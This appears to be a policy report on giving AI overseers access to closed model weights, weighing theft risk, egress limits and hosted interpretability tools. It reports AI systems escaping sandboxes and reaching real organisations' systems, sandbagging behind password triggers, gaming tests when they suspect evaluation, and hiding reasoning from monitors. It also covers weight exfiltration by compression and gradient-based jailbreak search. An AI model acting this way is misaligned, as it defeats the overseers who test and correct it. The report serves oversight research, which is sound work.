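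If an evaluator keeps a copy of the weights on a server less secure than the developer's cluster, the developer's own security loses much of its value. Suppose the cluster has a 1% chance of theft each year and the evaluator's server has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the annual chance of theft from at least one is 5.95%. The developer could spend heavily to halve the risk at its own cluster, but the total would fall only to about 5.5%. Removing the evaluator's copy instead would lower it to 1%.

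In practice the two systems share some weaknesses. If both run the same AI software, an attacker who finds one flaw may get into both, so the second copy adds less risk than calculated. Separate administrators, buildings and suppliers still add separate risks.

Centralising also has a cost for oversight, because whoever runs the only copy can watch the overseers' tests or interrupt them.

### How long it takes to move the weights

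A large model takes time to steal. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second can send the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Outgoing capacity | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
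| 100 gigabytes per day | 10 days |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 100 days |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days |

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. A device between the cluster and the outside world counts the outgoing data and blocks anything above the limit. An attacker can still get in, but stealing the weights could take years instead of an evening. In that time the developer may notice the theft, or the model may become obsolete.

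RAND calls for hardware to enforce output limits at SL4 and above, where it no longer trusts software for critical protections because an attacker who controls a server could switch off a limit that runs on it. Some of its experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user of a text chatbot generates ten pages, or about 30 kilobytes, a day. A service with 100 million such users would send out three terabytes a day, so a daily limit on outgoing data that was high enough for its customers would also be high enough for three copies of the model. Ten overseers need far less, so a copy used only for oversight can have a much tighter limit than one that serves the public.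 This is one of the few ways in which the oversight copy could be safer.

An egress limit covers only the network, though. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the building also needs searches and blocked ports. Each new copy also adds its own daily allowance for outgoing data. If two systems can each send out a gigabyte a day, a thief with access to both could take half the weights from each and finish in 500 days instead of 1,000.

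### What overseers still have to send out

Overseers mostly need to send out text, such as test scores, written findings and transcripts of worrying exchanges. A million words take up about six megabytes.

Data from inside the model takes up far more space. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations per token. That makes two megabytes per token, so the activations for 500 tokens, less than a page of text, would fill a gigabyte. A full set of gradients has one value for every parameter, so it can be as large as the weights, and a fully fine-tuned model is another copy of them.

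Overseers therefore have to analyse this material on the machines that hold the weights and send out only the results. The limit should allow occasional larger files, such as evidence for a regulator, but the developer shouldn't be the only party that can approve them, because it could then withhold evidence against itself.

### How compression weakens the limits

Brown and colleagues found that thieves could compress model weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them, with little loss of quality, if they used some computing power to restore the model afterwards. The researchers estimate that this could shorten a theft from months to days.

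Their compression ratios are measured against a model stored at two bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would shrink from two terabytes to 125 gigabytes at the lower ratio and 20 gigabytes at the higher one. Brown and colleagues also assume a fixed chance each day that the developer detects the theft. The table uses 1% a day as an illustration.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte per day | Chance of finishing undetected |
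|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 0.004% |
| Weights compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 125 days | 28% |
| Weights compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 days | 82% |

The experiments used small models with public weights. The 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Brown and colleagues saw signs that larger models are easier to compress, so the problem may be worse for frontier models, but they tested no model close to a trillion parameters.

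A developer should still base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would be worth stealing, rather than the size of the file, and should cap the total as well as the daily rate. Over a review of 20 business days, one gigabyte a day adds up to 20 gigabytes, which is the whole model at the highest compression. At 50 megabytes a day, the total would be one gigabyte, a twentieth of the compressed model. Overseers could still send out about eight million words a day, so the limit would barely affect written findings.

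Brown and colleagues also tested defences and favoured forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that help trace a stolen model. They found these cheap and reasonably robust. A developer that had to hand out several copies could mark each one differently to identify which one leaked. This might deter a careless custodian, but it wouldn't recover the leaked weights.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

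At least one developer has already placed a second copy of closed weights on a government system. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its reasoning model o3. Keating (2026) describes the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article that van der Weij quoted on the forum LessWrong. The copy was for research, but an oversight body that wanted its own copy of a model would need a similar arrangement.

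The weights went onto Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with two other nuclear security laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in late August that o3 was running there on a classified network. According to Keating, Venado had been used for a wide range of scientific research and moved to the secure network only that month. If so, the weights spent about three months on a less isolated machine.

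OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. These safeguards on how the laboratories use the models mainly address misuse. The armed delivery and the classified network do more to prevent theft. OpenAI and the laboratory have said much less in public about who administers the weights, whether they are encrypted during use, and who will delete them when the model is retired.

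One copy can also involve several organisations. Venado, for example, is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment.

A classified network at a nuclear weapons laboratory is probably better protected than an evaluator's office, so putting o3's weights there may have added little risk. But such a laboratory also attracts the most capable spies, and RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. Theft of an oversight copy would also matter more, because overseers often need to inspect a model before anyone outside the developer has used it, whereas OpenAI was already selling access to o3 when the laboratory received the weights.

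### AI agents as auditors

Overseers can use AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, to read logs or test another model. An agent with a login is one more system that can reach the weights or the data around them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) counts such agents as potential insiders, as Delaney and colleagues do. It points out that most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to personnel, and so may not cover a model. The paper recommends testing each agent in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and tightening controls as problems appear.

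A hundred AI agents built on one model share the same motives and weaknesses, unlike a hundred human auditors, so an attacker who finds a way to mislead one agent can probably mislead them all. This is an important difference between the risks from AI models and from people, although the two have been called "functionally indistinguishable".

Anthropic has measured how often its Claude models leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

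*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, escaped less often than its predecessors in controlled tests. Agents should reach outside in far fewer than a fifth to a third of ordinary audits, because most audits would not offer such a temptation. If one audit in a hundred did, an agent would reach outside in two or three audits out of a thousand.

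O’Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool to report weaknesses. But models may behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis suggested that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic has published little on how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the rates outside tests could be higher.

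Models have also reached real systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs at Britain's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and was testing hacking ability with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the figure is weak evidence about routine audits.

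In four more incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests that a single outside partner had built for Anthropic. The partner's environment was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Such incidents are evidently rare, but the weak point in these four was a system that an evaluator had added.

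Even a correctly configured sandbox may fail to contain a model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The models in all these incidents were being tested, not working as auditors, and neither company has reported that they took a frontier model's weights. An auditing agent could start much closer to the weights, so it should have its own login with narrow permissions, not the overseer's.

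If the agent's own model runs on another company's servers, everything the agent reads leaves the protected system. An agent that sent 200,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps a day would send out about 0.8 gigabytes a day, far above a limit of 50 megabytes. Overseers could avoid this by installing the agent's model inside the protected system, alongside the model being overseen. If a rival developer made the agent's model, its weights would then need protection from the host.

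## What overseers can find with access to model internals

Overseers may miss important problems if they see only a model's answers. The model might pursue an objective it never mentions, or score badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. It might behave well only when it detects signs of a test, and its safeguards might fail against a prompt that no tester thought of. Activations, gradients and fine-tuning could help overseers investigate each of these problems.

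| Task | What the overseer computes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden objective | Activations on many prompts, then a search for patterns that match a concept | Hosted: reading activations |
| Bringing out concealed abilities | A short fine-tuning run on a worked example, then the same test again | Hosted: fine-tuning |
| Checking whether good behaviour depends on suspecting a test | The pattern of activations that goes with such suspicion, then the model's behaviour without that pattern | Hosted: reading and changing activations |
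| Attacking safeguards efficiently | Gradients that show which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely | Hosted: gradients |

None of these tasks requires a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. An auditor who can run any process on the weights, but can't copy them, can use all ten model-testing techniques it lists. The added security risk then comes mainly from another person having a login, not from another copy of the weights. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much more overseers can learn from the internals than from questioning the model carefully.

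### A model trained to hide its objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The training material included documents describing these flaws, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The model learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and further training taught the model not to reveal why.

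Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had neither and could only send prompts and read the answers.

The experiment can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, so it is weaker support for giving overseers the weights than it first appears. The documents about reward models were in the training data, so a team could search for them without using the weights. The successful teams used several methods, including training-data searches, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns people can often label with a concept. To find out which access mattered, researchers would need to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

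Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

The distinction between training data and weights matters for security because a thief who steals the data doesn't get a working model, although the data may reveal a developer's methods. If overseers' findings came mostly from the data, a laboratory could let them search it without giving them access to the weights. Real training data might be less helpful, however, because a model that picked up a bad objective by accident would probably not have learned it from documents that describe it.

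### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model conceals its abilities in these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could end up with too few safeguards.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this problem at Britain's AI Security Institute with two teams of three or four people. The first team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many different tests. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its "password" was a small change in how the prompt indented the list of available tools. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the testers.

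The second team, which held the weights throughout, had to work out which models were underperforming. For the first 160 working hours it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not use gradients or train the models. For another 80 hours it could also fine-tune them.

| Model | Truth | Testers' suspicion without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
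| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The testers judged one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They initially wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded high confidence, but having the weights clearly didn't keep them from approving the wrong model.

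The activations had in fact pointed to Cedar. The testers had built probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results to give a score. They had each model play honest and dishonest characters, then chose the numbers so that dishonest statements scored higher. Cedar's scores were high across many tests. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and they made Maple look suspicious because the testers had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. The testers couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, so they relied mostly on prompts, which misled them.

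Fine-tuning worked much better. The testers repeatedly trained the suspect model, Cedar, on one correct solution written by a stronger model, and its scores jumped when they ran the test again. Even training it on a single science question raised its hacking score by 17 percentage points, which suggested that it already had the ability.

The same method misled them about Oak. They ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise, so they trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking and concluded that it was probably benign. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking example, its score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised the score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning may overstate how much a model was hiding. Fine-tuning also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab was hiding nothing.

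An overseer often needs to know only whether a model has an ability, not whether the model is hiding it. Fine-tuning works well for this because it brought out the full performance of both underperforming models with one example per task. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models to remove possible sandbagging before relying on a test. Charnock and colleagues' scale includes fine-tuning in grey-box access, so the most useful tool in this experiment didn't need white-box access.

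Real sandbagging might be harder to remove than a password lock. A model that reasons about its situation could perform well when it recognises that it is being trained and still underperform elsewhere. Overseers also need correct solutions to train the model on, which may not exist for open-ended research tasks.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* is a larger and more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour to some models through documents that described it and to others through conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each model not to confess.

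An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface.

The best tools were black-box. One removes the conversation formatting and has the model continue raw text. Another has the model write the user's next message, and a third supplies the opening words of the model's reply. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for these tools, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Without those prompts, the agent did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tools.

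White-box tools helped much less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than one point of difference |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
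| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Access to internals sometimes helped the agent find behaviour that it usually missed with chat alone. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But two of the improved black-box tools each raised this to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent uncover this. When the agent asked that model to write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

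One white-box tool lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. It added a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's activations, to get the model to reveal its fault. But the model often described faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

In other cases, the evidence was sound but the agent couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

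A human expert or a better agent might have followed that clue. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and well behind the best agents of late 2026, so *AuditBench* probably understates how useful activations could be. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly claims that human auditors can find hidden objectives with white-box tools, while automated agents struggle to turn the noisy output into a theory of what is wrong. The game that Marks and colleagues ran is weak evidence for the claim about human auditors because of its confound.

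Access to activations is much more useful when a laboratory gives it to a specialist who has time to use it. Giving the same access to ten generalists would add ten possible sources of leaks and might not lead to any detections.

The successful "black-box" tools use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chatbot account usually doesn't let a user remove the conversation's formatting or write the start of the reply. To let overseers use these tools, a developer would have to give them control over the raw text that enters the model, but it could do so without showing them any activations.

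### Attacking safeguards with gradients

A tester checking whether a model's refusals can fail has to find a prompt that defeats them. One common attack adds a string of odd-looking text to a forbidden request and changes the string piece by piece until the model complies.

If the string has 20 positions and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 entries, there are two million ways to change one position. A tester with black-box access would have to send each changed prompt to the model to see whether the change made a forbidden answer more likely. A tester with gradients can estimate the effect of all two million changes in a single backward calculation, then try only the most promising few hundred. Repeating this many times can produce a working attack in hours.

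Overseers without access to a model's weights can sometimes test it with attacks built on other models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from models with public weights to build strings of text that get models to comply with harmful requests, then tried them on closed models. The strings worked roughly half the time on GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. An overseer who relied on these attacks might therefore have judged Claude 2 very safe, without knowing whether an attack built from Claude 2's own gradients would have worked more often.

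With deeper access, a tester can alter the model's activations directly to make it comply, instead of relying on a prompt. This is a harsher test than any user could apply, so passing it is stronger evidence that the model is safe, but a model that fails may still be safe enough in practice.

Gradients matter less for judging what a thief could do, since a thief can train the refusals away and doesn't need a clever prompt.

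### What became of the 2024 case for white-box audits

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, because a model accepts far too many to try them all. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than query them. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, and an auditor who sees only the finished product can't study the model separately from its filters. Casper and colleagues expected white-box access to let auditors run stronger attacks, study the causes of bad behaviour and reveal dormant abilities through fine-tuning.

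*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended simpler audits, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It noted that auditors can easily repeat black-box queries, that the results match what the system does in practice, and that some of the risks of deeper access are lower. It did not settle when auditors would need deeper access.

The sandbagging games most clearly support Casper and colleagues' claims about fine-tuning. They also support the warning that output-only testing can miss a fault completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports this warning too, because its black-box auditors failed to detect a model's hidden loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured. Overseers no longer need white-box access to resolve one of the complaints from 2024, because a developer can let them query a version of the model without its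 filters.

The case for interpretability tools has weakened. *Pando* (2026) suggests one reason earlier studies may have overrated them. When good questions alone would get the answer, a white-box tool may appear to help even if it only led auditors to ask those questions. To control for this, the study gave each white-box method and the black-box method it was compared with the same record of queries and answers. When models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

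A dishonest model is the more worrying case, though, and models built for auditing experiments may reveal their faults too readily to represent it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models that researchers trained to reason about medical cases with a planted bias. The more readily a model stated its bias, the better black-box auditing worked (correlation 0.79). Black-box tools may therefore look better in such experiments than they would against a model that conceals its faults. This doesn't show that white-box tools would do better, since those in *AuditBench* did worst on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

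On this evidence, overseers who want to find hidden abilities and objectives gain most from fine-tuning the model and controlling its raw prompts. The case for access to activations is stronger when the model changes its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested.

### When a model suspects a test

Output-only testing assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on models before their release. It finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

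*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

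By the 3/N rule used earlier for leaks, 1,000 tests without misbehaviour would normally suggest that the true rate is below 0.3%. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of them, and behaved better as a result, only the other 40 would be evidence about ordinary use, and they can rule out only rates above 7.5%.

This is a worst case, because a model may wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. An overseer who sees only the outputs has no good way to tell whether awareness of the test changed the model's behavior. Anthropic used internals to investigate this in the audit of Mythos 5.2 mentioned earlier. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal state tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The score was 6 or higher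 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If 43% of the 1,000 tests above also scored 6 or higher, the other 570 would still be informative and could rule out rates above about 0.5%. That would narrow the uncertainty a great deal, provided the investigator read the internals correctly.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model that is told it is being tested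 may also react differently from one that comes to suspect it on its own.

Test awareness is already causing trouble for evaluators. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. After Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people during a British test, newer models behaved better in follow-up experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

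When a model may believe a test is simulated, bad behaviour remains more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model claims to think nothing is real.

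Overseers could once partly solve this problem by reading the model's written reasoning, which often mentioned the test, but this method is also becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when asked, though not when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

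### Suppressing the suspicion

If a model's suspicion leaves a trace in its activations, an overseer can try to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. The simplest method starts with two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like ordinary use. The overseer averages the activations for each set and subtracts:

v = (average for tests) − (average for ordinary use)

While the model runs, the overseer then replaces its activations a with

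a′ = a − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model misbehaves more often after the change, its good behaviour may have depended on the suspicion.

Hua and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing a model's activations can make it behave as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contains a clear sign of a test. They had trained the model to add type hints, which are optional labels, to its computer code in tests but not in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that changing activations affected the behavior of a model with eight billion parameters on three separate tasks. Random changes of the same size didn't reproduce these effects, which suggests that they depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. The model's accuracy fell only modestly.

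Adding a sentence to the prompt sometimes works better than changing a model's activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers built a model that produced a particular marker when it took a situation for a test. Stating in the prompt that this was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while changing the activations had a weaker effect. Overseers could try such a prompt with black-box access, but a frontier model may have less reason to believe it.

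In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed two models' awareness of being tested to see whether it had been hiding the models' tendency to protect themselves from replacement. The models' self-preservation scores didn't rise, which is evidence that the original measurement was sound. The researchers couldn't apply the method to Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose weights are closed, or to DeepSeek-R1.

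A large drop in measured evaluation awareness may leave the relevant kind unchanged. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports two kinds of remark in the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. In some runs the model treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and in others as a test of its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. An overseer who reports only that awareness fell by half could have removed mostly one kind or mostly the other, with very different effects on behaviour.

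The most relevant experiment is Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of its main behavioural tests where the model's written reasoning didn't mention a test. When it suppressed those signs, some measures of good behaviour got worse. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes this combination of methods as perhaps the most innovative part of the company's report. The experiment is also the clearest case in which internals revealed something about a frontier model that its outputs did not show. But Anthropic was studying its own model, and an outside overseer would need the right to change activations to check the finding.

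More realistic tests can also reduce models' suspicion that they are being tested, and they need no access to internals. UK AISI, the British institute, simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company and found that models much less often considered that they might be in a test than in the standard version. It took some of the tasks from its own staff's use of such agents. Realism may become harder to maintain as models get better at spotting small differences, and the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 came after this work, so overseers will probably need both methods.

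### Planted faults and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models in which researchers had planted a fault. The largest model had about 120 billion parameters, while frontier models are probably several times larger. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training to instil one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, so planted faults may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly notes that nobody knows whether the gains from tools that help auditors predict a model's behaviour carry over from planted behaviours to natural ones.

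Researchers need to know the right answer to score an auditor, but a real overseer doesn't know it. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a model without one. That false-positive rate could matter more than the detection rate. Suppose one frontier model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and a tool detects 58% of such faults but also flags 20% of sound models. Only about 13% of the models it flags would have a serious hidden fault. The 20% is an assumption, but not an especially pessimistic one, because testers in the sandbagging game wrongly suspected all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second.

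The experiments also don't measure how much harm access prevents. A discovery counts as a success whether the model flatters its users or inserts security flaws, and no developer had to decide whether to delay a release because of a discovery. To compare the benefit of access with an added percentage point of theft risk, an overseer would need two figures that the experiments don't provide: how common serious hidden faults are in frontier models, and how often finding one changes what the developer does.

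## Running, inspecting and modifying a model without receiving a copy

A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines doesn't have to choose between handing over a copy and allowing only questions.

### Eight separate rights

White-box access bundles together several rights that a developer could grant one at a time.

| Right | What an overseer does with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
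| Query the model | Tests its behaviour, with or without filters | Answers that could train an imitation |
| Read token probabilities | Measures how close the model came to giving a different answer | Details of the architecture, possibly the last layer |
| Read activations | Looks for patterns linked to deception or to suspicion of a test | The architecture and, with enough readings, some weights |
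| Alter activations | Checks whether a pattern causes a behaviour | A way to switch off refusals, and a quicker way to work out weights |
| Compute gradients | Searches for inputs that defeat safeguards or set off hidden behaviour | Working attacks, and some weights |
| Fine-tune | Brings out concealed abilities | A version without refusals, for as long as the host keeps it |
| Run arbitrary code | Builds any test, including new kinds | Whatever the machine can read, including the weights |
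| Download the weights | Works without the developer's help or knowledge | A complete copy |

A developer can grant the right to inspect a model separately from the right to modify it. Developers have sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers who never see an activation, and an overseer could read activations without being able to change anything.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches common tests to the access each one needs. An overseer can look for concepts one layer at a time using only that layer's activations. Tracing a circuit, a group of components that together perform one function, requires broader access. Gradients can help find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

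Tlaie and Farrell also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. If this includes the right to run arbitrary code, it's very close to letting the evaluator download the weights, because a program on the machine that holds them may be able to read them, compress them and hide pieces of them among test results. The only remaining barriers to copying would be the machine's permissions and its egress limit. A developer that wants to protect its weights should therefore be much more reluctant to allow arbitrary code than to grant any other right over a hosted model.

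### How a hosted experiment works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an American research service that lets scientists study the internals of large models on shared computers. They write their experiments with nnsight, a free software library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the system with a small experiment in which a user gives an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to a high value to see what happens.

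1. The user's computer loads an outline of the model, which gives the names and sizes of its parts but contains no weights.
2. The user writes a few lines of code that specify the prompt, the three neurons, their new value and the result to save. The library doesn't run this code yet. It records each operation in a graph, which shows where the experiment reads from the model's calculation and where it changes it.
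3. The library converts the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the file to the machines that hold the model. A very large model is spread across several machines, each of which receives the whole experiment but holds only a slice of the weights.
5. The machines run the prompt and make the user's changes at the marked points.
6. NDIF collects the values that the user marked to save, and the user's computer downloads them.

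In this experiment, the change reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The user sees this in the saved output, while the weights and all the other activations stay on the server.

Users can also compute gradients, train small additional models and change weights in this way. Many calculations can run entirely on the server. An overseer who wants to compare 10,000 pairs of activations can have the server do it and return 10,000 scores.

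Changing activations where the model runs is faster as well as safer. Petals, an older system, sends activations to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF was much quicker for experiments that alter activations, because it avoids these transfers. Under a tight egress limit, the Petals approach might not work at all.

The file that the user sends is also easier to check than a program. In the 2024 design, it's a list of operations from a known set that includes 217 basic ones, so the host can see what an experiment will do before running it. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for several people to share one running copy, so each Garçon user needs their own, which is expensive.

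### What a frontier developer would have to add

NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, but say that companies could technically support the same kind of interface while keeping their weights secret.

Scale is one obstacle. The largest model in their paper has 405 billion parameters. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo by one of the system's creators, estimates that a trillion-parameter model would need several terabytes of memory on graphics processors. The standard software for serving models to many customers doesn't expose the models' internals, so a developer would probably have to run a separate copy for overseers on hardware that could otherwise earn money. Overseers might also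 have to wait for their jobs to run. A European service with the same design, described in *eDIF* (2025), has only a few workstation processors and runs jobs in the order they arrive.

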